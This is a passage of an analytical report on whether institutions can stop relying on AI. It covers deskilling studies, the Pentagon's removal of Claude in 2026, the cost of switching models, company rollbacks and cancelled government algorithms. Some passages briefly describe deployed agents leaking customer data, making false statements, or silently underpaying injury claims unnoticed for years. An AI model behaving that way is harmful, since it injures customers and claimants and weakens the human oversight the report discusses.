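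Experiments with AI have mostly tested whether people learn less in the first place. In one experiment, whether AI harmed learning depended on the tool's design. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students different versions of an AI system for mathematics practice. According to *The Capability Transfer*, students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. A version that withheld solutions and prompted students to work through the problems themselves raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not reduce exam scores.

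Newer experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) are consistent with this. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* reports that AI help in these experiments improved people's performance in mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had it, but could reduce their performance afterwards. Such short experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts. People who have just worked with AI may also put less effort into the next task without having lost any ability.

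The best-known evidence from experienced professionals is a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large intestine with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres, which introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI.

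The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. It notes that the Polish doctors' patients may have differed between the two periods in other ways, and that the season or a general trend could also have affected the results. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would have helped to rule out these explanations, but the Polish study had none.

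Other details make a real loss of skill less certain. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten so much in three months. They may have become less watchful because they were used to the AI's help, and that habit might disappear quickly once the AI was gone. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination was also practically unchanged.

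A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill in doctors after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Their improvement with AI was statistically significant, but when adjusted for differences between patients, their detection rate after AI was removed was about the same as before they used it.

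The trial was too small to rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 percent among experienced doctors, although its confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the Polish study's main estimate. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. Doctors who had become less watchful might miss more of the smallest growths and still find the larger ones. This would fit the Polish finding that detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

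AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors later did better on quality measures, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

The medical evidence makes some decline in unaided performance plausible but does not establish a lasting loss of skill. In all of these studies, people kept doing the work themselves with help from AI. An agent that handles a whole claim takes away much more practice than a tool that puts a marker on a screen, so these results may understate the decline among staff who hand over entire tasks.

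### Is the old skill still needed?

If an agent stays available, affordable and reliable, losing the skill it replaced may do no harm. Few publishers need anyone who can set metal type. Requiring staff to preserve every old skill would be expensive, and much of the effort would be wasted.

*The Capability Transfer* argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it needs human experts to keep producing examples for it to learn from. A lathe keeps working even if nobody can shape metal by hand. The paper points to Stack Overflow, a forum whose programming questions and answers helped train the first AI models. New questions there fell from more than 200,000 a month at the 2014 peak to about 1,400 in July 2026.

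Stack Overflow is a weak example of the danger because the paper acknowledges that AI can generate its own practice where answers are easy to check, and a computer can test much of a program automatically. The argument is stronger for judgments whose results appear only years later, such as whether to settle a complicated injury claim.

People also use the old skill to notice an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent gets one claim in 1,000 wrong and a handler reviews 50 claims a day. The handler would see an average of one mistake every 20 working days, or about 12 a year. Someone who has never handled claims alone would have very few chances to learn what a mistake looks like, and would miss some of them. If the agent becomes more reliable, it makes fewer mistakes, which also gives handlers fewer chances to learn how to catch them.

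Handlers may develop a different, more useful skill, such as knowing which claims an agent tends to get wrong. *The Capability Transfer* leaves open whether people can learn this by working with AI and living with the consequences of its errors. If a senior employee approves every decision, that employee learns from the errors, but the juniors may not, because they don't bear the consequences.

How much of the old skill an institution should keep also depends on how much warning it would have. An insurer that has to give up its agent can process claims more slowly while staff relearn the work, but a pilot whose automation fails has no time to relearn. In one study cited by Park and colleagues, 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator after long use of automation, although they had kept their manual flying skills well.

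## What happened when the Pentagon had to remove Claude?

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense gave itself six months to stop using Claude, the only leading AI model on its classified networks, but it took a little over seven months.

Anthropic, Claude's maker, announced a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The Pentagon already had other suppliers, since OpenAI, Google and xAI had contracts of the same size. But an official said in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the military's shared cloud service.

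The department's leaders seem to have noticed their dependence late. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled a "whoa moment" in early 2026 when they realised that they had no alternative to one software provider. Even then, the Pentagon was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Claude.

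The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that restrictions set by a supplier could endanger military operations. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which it said threatened democratic values, or fully autonomous weapons, for which it said AI was not yet reliable enough.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Hegseth was therefore asking the Pentagon to change suppliers, not to work without AI.

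A memo of 6 March from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's technology. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical missions "where no viable alternative exists" (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). She told officials to start with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). One contracts lawyer expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

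### What slowed the removal

Claude mainly sifted through large numbers of intelligence reports, found patterns and summarised them. Much of this happened inside the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to militaries for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

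Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* and said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

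Kahn also pointed out that users have to learn a new model's mistakes. An analyst who has used Claude for a year knows which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, the analyst may keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. This makes switching harder even when the new model is just as good.

Some staff delayed the removal on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to move to a rival at once or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

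Waiting had what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If moving one workflow takes 100 hours and there is a 40 percent chance of a settlement, a team that moves immediately will waste 40 hours on average. A team that waits avoids that waste, but if no settlement comes, it will need testers and security reviewers at the same time as every other team that waited.

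The bet on a settlement looked reasonable for months. In August a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the company was "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael replied the next day that the designation still stood. The appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By then the original deadline had passed.

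Other units acted immediately. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publication Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

Passing the order down the chain of command also took time. Davies issued a second, nearly identical memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days. The Air Force did not pass the instruction on until 21 May, in an order of less than one page, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). By then, 49 days had passed. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July and gave them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products. Many would have found this difficult because software companies build on each other's products, so a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude.

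### When did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

Whether the Pentagon finished late depends on which deadline is used. Hegseth's six-month deadline was 27 August. The 180-day deadlines in Davies's first and second memos were 2 September and 29 September, respectively.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It is hard to know how much work the last tenth required. A department that had replaced nine simple chat tools but still had to convert one large intelligence database would have moved 90 percent of its systems, but perhaps done less than half of the work.

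The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The confirmation came 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and six days after the last official one. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site inews24, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Accounts of the final months differ. Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", which would mean by about July. But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence work in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) on the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

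Michael's own figure allows for some late use, since a tenth of the work had not moved by 10 September. The accounts conflict only if the operations against Iran were using Claude through Maven. Even then, Michael may have meant that Maven's standard model had changed, even though some units still ran older workflows. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in a quick, complete break. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so their knowledge and motives are hard to judge. The statement that use had ended by early October is much better supported than any date for Maven.

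Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is well placed to know, but he also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. His claim is also hard to reconcile with what one official told Reuters in the spring, that staff were doing some of Claude's tasks by hand. Sankar's claim may be true of combat operations but not of office work.

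### Which forecasts were right?

Before the removal and in its first weeks, people gave very different estimates of how long it would take.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to hand over to another provider | Hegseth, who gave the order | A little over seven months |
| Three months or longer until the military had an equally powerful tool on classified networks | Unnamed people familiar with the dispute, in Defense One | Probably right, since tests of rival models were still under way in June |
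| Twelve months or longer to replace the capability | The same people | Too long for removing Claude, unclear for matching everything it did |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Saunders, a contractor's chief executive | Too long for Maven, if Michael's account is right |
| "Simple to swap out the models" | A source close to Palantir, in Scientific American | Perhaps true of the installation, but not of the whole transition |

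The tests in June involved models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Hegseth's figure came closest, but it was an order rather than a prediction, and he could push others to meet it. The source close to Palantir had a reason to make the change sound easy, because Palantir wanted to keep its customers. Saunders had helped the military adopt chatbots and knew the normal procedure. His estimate may have been quite accurate for a routine replacement that no senior official was trying to speed up.

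Officials did not always overestimate how long changes would take. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In February, another official expected more leading models on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work, before the summer. In September, Vincent said military versions of such models had only recently come online there.

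The forecast that replacing the capability would take a year or more is the hardest to judge, because the Pentagon could stop using Claude without having an equally useful tool. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Both could be right, because the rival models had half a year to improve in between.

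In September another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

### Why the replacement was possible

The Pentagon had advantages that many institutions would lack. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and xAI also gained access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to help with a smooth transition, according to Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. A bankrupt supplier could not have offered that help. The Pentagon was also replacing software, whereas rural carriers had to send crews to scattered sites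 to remove Huawei equipment.

Claude's role was more limited than some of the reporting implied. Kahn described the military's use of it as closer to a chatbot than an agent acting freely. It ran on top of existing software and could not trigger a weapon or anything else in the physical world. Some developers had built agents to sift through data and were frustrated at losing them, but the Pentagon did not have to replace thousands of agents that carried out whole tasks on their own. An institution that did could need much longer to make the change.

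Even so, the case is good evidence that an institution can replace an AI supplier even after the supplier's model is "deeply embedded", as Michael called Claude. The Pentagon did so in about seven months, during a war, with firm orders from the top and rival suppliers ready to take over. The cost is less well documented than the time, so the case does not show whether a smaller institution could afford to do the same.

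Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. The department now uses models from several companies, which should make the next replacement easier but does not prepare the military to work without AI.

### Could the work have gone back to people?

The best evidence of what happened is one official's remark to Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large data sets with Microsoft Excel. People did take this work back, at least for a time. Claude had entered classified work only in late 2024, so most of them would still have remembered how to do it. The official described the shift as wasteful, but the remark does not show how many tasks were involved or how much slower the work became.

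Returning to human work would be far harder for military targeting. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At the old speed, producing a new plan of that size every day would take 14 teams of 50, or 700 planners. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them.

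Sankar's figures describe his own company's product and don't separate the language model's contribution from that of the rest of Maven. The military could also respond to the loss of AI by planning fewer strikes instead of hiring hundreds of planners. So whether its use of AI in targeting is practically irreversible depends partly on whether commanders would accept a slower war.

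## What happens when other organisations withdraw AI from their work?

The Pentagon replaced its AI supplier because of a political dispute. Companies often change models for ordinary reasons, such as a lower price, and a few have announced that they were giving work back to people. Some of these reversals were smaller than the headlines suggested.

### Replacing the model

Many companies have installed gateways, software between their applications and the AI suppliers, so that an engineer can switch models by changing one line of code, but in practice the switch usually takes much longer. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent of all respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system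 in the past year while keeping the application around it.

Among those respondents, 70 percent said the change took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36 percent said it took more than a month. Only 13 percent said it took almost no effort. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55 percent. The other 45 percent either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. About a fifth of all respondents had therefore seen a replacement go wrong, at least at first.

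Engineers fit their software to the model they start with. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that a new model "just maybe acts differently". PayPal further trained one model for its shopping agent on the company's own examples, but later decided to do less of this, partly because it would have to repeat the training for every new model. In lock-in terms, PayPal lowered its switching cost by making fewer specialised investments.

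The survey percentages are imprecise. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June round of the same survey series had 101 self-selected respondents in the part on coordinating agents. If the October round was about the same size, about 47 respondents had replaced a model, and the 13 percent who found it easy would be six people. Sampling error alone would then put the true figure for "a few weeks or more" between about 57 and 83 percent.

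VentureBeat also asked about replacing the model, which does not always mean changing suppliers. A company that moved from one OpenAI model to the next would have answered yes, even though it kept its contract and probably its security approvals. The survey may therefore understate the work of changing suppliers. A company can return to its old model only while the supplier still offers it.

Most companies can bear a delay of a few weeks or months for a single application, but the time adds up when an institution has many. If each replacement took a team four weeks, a bank with 40 applications and five teams of engineers would need 32 weeks, about as long as the Pentagon took.

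### What a 74 percent rollback rate means

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74 percent of large companies that had used AI agents to talk to customers had rolled back or shut down an agent. This does not show that three-quarters of them gave up agents altogether, which would leave little reason to worry about irreversibility.

Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and telephone services to businesses, commissioned the survey. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), it covered 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries in January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel company recruited them. The survey left out organisations that neither used AI in customer communications nor planned to, so it would have missed any that had tried it and permanently abandoned it.

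Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The most common cause was leaks of personal or customer data, cited by 31 percent of respondents. Another 22 percent cited false statements or risks to the brand, and 16 percent cited decisions that nobody could audit, while 24 percent answered no.

The question sets no minimum duration, so a company that switched off a chatbot for an afternoon counts the same as one that abandoned it permanently. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), a summary for North America, describes engineers diagnosing and rebuilding an agent after a rollback, which suggests that many of these agents returned to use. Most of the companies also planned to expand their use of AI. According to Sinch, about 62 percent had live agents, and 88 percent planned to have them by the end of 2026.

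The figure also counts companies that rolled back at least one agent, as TechRadar makes clear, rather than individual agents. Suppose each agent has a 20 percent chance of being switched off at some point, independently of the others. A company with six agents then has a 74 percent chance of switching off at least one, even though four in five agents are never switched off.

The rate was higher, at 81 percent, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch thinks these companies notice failures that others miss. That may be right, but they may also run more agents and have run them for longer. In the example, a seventh agent would raise the chance from 74 to 79 percent.

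The survey gives some indication of what happens while an agent is off. In North America, 32 percent of respondents named a longer support queue as the biggest effect of a failure, making it the second most common answer after damage to the company's reputation. Sinch gives the example of a chatbot that does the work of 20 support staff. When it fails, the remaining employees have to take on that work. They may manage for a day or two but not for a year, so even many short shutdowns would be weak evidence that companies can do without their agents.

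### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

The payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a company going back from AI to people. In February 2024 it introduced a customer-service assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's chats, according to CX Dive. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna also stopped hiring and said the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents.

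About 15 months after the launch, Klarna appeared to change course. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company was recruiting people so that customers could always talk to a human. The recruits would work from home and log in when they wanted to, much as Uber drivers do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outside contractors.

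Klarna was therefore changing who did the human part of the work without reducing the AI's share. According to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*, the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and the company still expected its workforce to shrink as people left. The pilot was looking for students, professionals and entrepreneurs for a new kind of job, although some accounts describe Klarna as rehiring its former staff.

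Since then Klarna has used more AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant could do the work of 853 agents and had saved 60 million dollars, according to CX Dive. Computer Weekly reported that the company's workforce had fallen from about 5,500 to below 3,000 in three years, with AI taking over the work of people who left. In November 2026 Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another AI assistant, which shops for customers and handles their returns.

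If Klarna turned off its AI assistant, people would have to answer three times as many inquiries, though many of the extra ones would be simple. The assistant does the work of 853 full-time agents. If "a few thousand" contractors means between 2,000 and 4,000 full-time agents, replacing it would take between 21 and 43 percent more staff. That would be expensive, but the existing agents already know the job and could train the new ones. Klarna looks more dependent on AI when measured by the share of inquiries AI handles than by the amount of labour it replaces.

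The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to replace some staff with a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with the bot on its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that staff said their workload was rising and that the union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. The union said managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls.

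*CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reported on 21 August that the bank had reversed the cuts. The bank admitted to Information Age that the jobs had not been redundant, and apologised. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout. The bank did not have to recruit or train replacements, because the people who could do the work were still there.

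The plan may have failed so quickly because 2,000 calls are a week's work for fewer than 20 people. The bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff, and the centre takes about 50,000 calls a day, according to Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*. That is between 100 and 150 calls per employee per week. The two figures come from different years, and some of the staff probably don't answer telephones. If so, those who do each handle more calls, and the number of jobs saved would be even smaller.

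The bank reversed the job cuts but apparently kept the bot, and within a year it had greatly expanded its use of AI. Tarre reports that the bank's new customer-service platform handles more than two million conversations a month, and that in May 2026 about 85 percent of self-service messaging conversations ended without the customer having to leave the messaging channel. The union counts more than 1,000 jobs cut at the bank in 2026, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), while the bank says that more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles. Many of the jobs cut were in technology, so the total does not show how many people could still answer the telephones.

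Neither company withdrew AI from a task. Klarna added people alongside its assistant, and the bank cancelled a plan to cut staff. Both decisions preserved some human capacity to fall back on.

### Cancelled government algorithms

Governments offer clearer examples of withdrawal, though most are older than today's AI agents. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. These systems made decisions or helped officials make them, for instance by flagging possible welfare fraud.

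Only 31 of the 61 cases were true rollbacks, in which officials cancelled a system they had already put to use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, although some of the police forces involved may already have tried it. Nine systems ended after a pilot and three during development.

Doubts within government about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical journalism to 24, legal action to 19, and concerns within government about privacy, fairness or discrimination to 13. Most cancellations had more than one cause, with an average of 2.4. Outside pressure mattered a great deal once a system was in use, and 18 of the 31 cancellations at that stage resulted from a government review or a legal challenge.

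These reasons explain why governments wanted to stop, but not why they were able to, which matters more for irreversibility. Redden and colleagues' case studies are more helpful here. Eight of the 12 concern systems in use, and one of the eight covers two systems in Los Angeles.

| System | Where | Purpose | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Michigan | Detecting fraud in unemployment benefits | 2013–2015 |
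| Rapid Safety Feedback | Illinois | Child protection | 2015–2017 |
| Robodebt | Australia | Finding overpaid benefits | 2016–2019 |
| PRECOBS | Baden-Württemberg, Germany | Predicting crime | 2015–2019 |
| Harm Risk Assessment Tool | Durham, England | Assessing offenders | 2016–2020 |
| SyRI | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | 2014–2020 |
| Risk-based verification | Several British councils | Checking benefit claims | 2013–2020 |
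| LASER | Los Angeles | Predicting crime | 2011–2018 |
| PredPol | Los Angeles | Predicting crime | 2009–2020 |

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol after 11 years, which shows that long use does not by itself prevent withdrawal. PredPol suggested where crimes were likely to happen, but officers still patrolled. When the suggestions stopped, the police lost a source of advice, but nobody had to relearn how to do the work. Several of the other systems also ranked people or places for officials, who then acted on the ranking. An agent that handles an insurance claim from beginning to end takes over far more of the job.

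*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision from above to stop developing or using a harmful system, "usually due to calls from below". It distinguishes this from repair, in which an organisation improves the system and keeps it. Many of the rollbacks in Sinch's survey would probably count as repairs. The definition covers only harmful systems, so it leaves out an institution that wants to drop an agent for another reason, such as a price rise. Such an institution could not rely on protesters or a court to force the decision.

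### Limits on AI in schools

The two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced limits on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York announced a ban for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. These limits apply to students, so teachers and school offices can presumably go on using AI.

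An organisation's announcement that it is withdrawing AI does not show that people have stopped using it. A school district can block chatbots on its own computers, but students can still use them at home on their own phones, so falling use on school devices would not show that students were doing their homework unaided. Supervised written work in the classroom would be a better test, because students who rely on a chatbot at home would have to write without it.

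Teachers can return to familiar methods fairly easily, since chatbots became common only after 2022 and most teachers worked for years without them. But a twelve-year-old who has used a chatbot for most written homework may have to learn to write without one for the first time.

### Why the easy cases were easy

The bank reversed its cuts within weeks, when its staff had hardly begun to adapt to the bot. But organisations can also withdraw AI after long use, as the Los Angeles police did with PredPol after 11 years. At the bank, at Klarna and in the Los Angeles police, people were still doing all or a large part of the work every day. Short use makes withdrawal easier mainly because those people are still in place.

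Failures were also easy to see. At the Commonwealth Bank, the queue of calls grew and team leaders had to answer the phone. Welfare systems that wrongly accused people of fraud produced complaints and lawsuits. By contrast, an agent that slightly underpays complicated injury claims might provoke no reaction for years, because most claimants would never know they had been underpaid.

In most of these cases, one person or body could also make the decision. A bank's management can cancel redundancies, and a court can stop a government programme. But studies that define abandonment as a decision from above will find such a decision in every case, so they can't show how much that decision matters. The IRS also had a single leadership, yet it still uses its old master file.

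The most convincing explanation for why these organisations could withdraw AI is that their staff still did the work. The skill-loss models predict this, and the PredPol case helps distinguish it from the other explanation, that the AI had been in use for only a short time. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of cases. Testing the explanation would require comparing them with organisations that tried to withdraw AI after their staff had left.

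### The cases that nobody reports

Counts of rollbacks leave out organisations that want to remove an agent but can't. These organisations keep paying for the agent, so from outside they look like satisfied customers.

The surveys do not distinguish these organisations from the rest. In Sinch's survey, the 24 percent who had never rolled back an agent may include companies whose agents worked well and companies that, as Sinch suggests, failed to notice their agents' mistakes. They may also include companies that tolerated the mistakes because switching the agent off would have been worse. A company that has switched off a minor chatbot can still depend completely on another agent. Some of the companies in VentureBeat's survey that had not replaced a model may have been happy with it, while others may have wanted to replace it but given up because of the cost.

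Easy withdrawals are also missing from the record, because newspapers don't report that an office let its subscription to a transcription tool lapse. Redden and colleagues looked for publicly documented cancellations, acknowledged that their list might be incomplete, and noted that governments kept no registers of the systems they used. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent withdrawals that were difficult enough to cause a public argument but easy enough to complete.

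Nobody can therefore calculate from these cases how often withdrawal succeeds. Of the two gaps, the lack of documented failures matters more. Ten well-documented cases of organisations that tried to withdraw and failed would greatly strengthen the case that AI use can become practically irreversible, while another thousand lapsed subscriptions would not change the answer.

GAO's lists of old government computer systems include some that nobody has managed to replace, and they could be a model for finding organisations that want to withdraw an AI agent but can't. A similar study of AI would ask managers which agents they would remove if they could do so easily, and what had stopped them. It would have to promise anonymity, since few companies would publicly admit to being stuck with an unreliable agent.

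### Has a whole institution gone back?

None of these organisations returned to working without AI. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank expanded their use of it, and the two school districts restricted only students' use. Public bodies that cancelled an algorithm gave up one system and could keep any others they had. Outages sometimes force an institution to work without AI for a few hours, but this tests its emergency plans rather than its ability to keep working that way.

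There is no example of a complete return because few institutions have had agents doing whole tasks for more than a year or two, and an institution that is unhappy with one agent has little reason to give up all the others. The lack of an example therefore doesn't show that a complete return is impossible, but it does mean that any estimate of the cost of one has to come from models, or from technologies much simpler to replace than an experienced workforce.

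## Can a threshold be detected before it is crossed?

No institution is known to have given up AI completely, so nobody can locate the threshold by studying when others became unable to stop. A manager who wants to know whether it is near has to look for signs while the agents are still running. National adoption figures are the least useful of these signs, though they are the easiest to find.

### How many organisations use AI

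In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent of US businesses used AI, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among businesses with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7 percent over the latest six surveys.

Employees report more use than businesses do. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32 percent used it at least a few times a week and 16 percent used it daily.

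Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 55.9 percent of US businesses using the financial company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on payment records. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American companies.

None of these figures separates agents from chatbots. The best source on agents is a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Forty percent of respondents at organisations with over 1 billion dollars in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. Use is much lower within any one function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value,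 Not Hype*, 12 percent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

Changes in survey questions make longer trends hard to interpret. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). If the two series are joined, adoption appears to rise by about 15 points in a year, but roughly half of that comes from the new wording.

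The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Willison reports that, because of an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Gallup also changed its question about employers, adding a "don't know" option in the third quarter of 2025. Its latest figure, that 49 percent of employees work for an organisation that has integrated AI, therefore can't be compared with figures from before that change.

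### Two curves through the same figures

Researchers could not locate a threshold even with a survey whose wording never changed. Suppose the survey shows that 10 percent of businesses use AI, and 25 percent do two years later. If the adoption share *S* follows a logistic curve with ceiling *M*, the ratio *S*/(*M* − *S*) grows at a constant rate.

If *M* is 30 percent, the ratio rises from 10/20 to 25/5, a tenfold increase in two years. The growth rate *r* is then ln(10)/2, or about 1.15. At the midpoint the ratio is 1, so the midpoint came ln(5)/1.15, or 1.4 years, before the second survey.

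If *M* is 90 percent, the ratio rises from 10/80 to 25/65. The growth rate is about 0.56, and the midpoint is still 1.7 years away.

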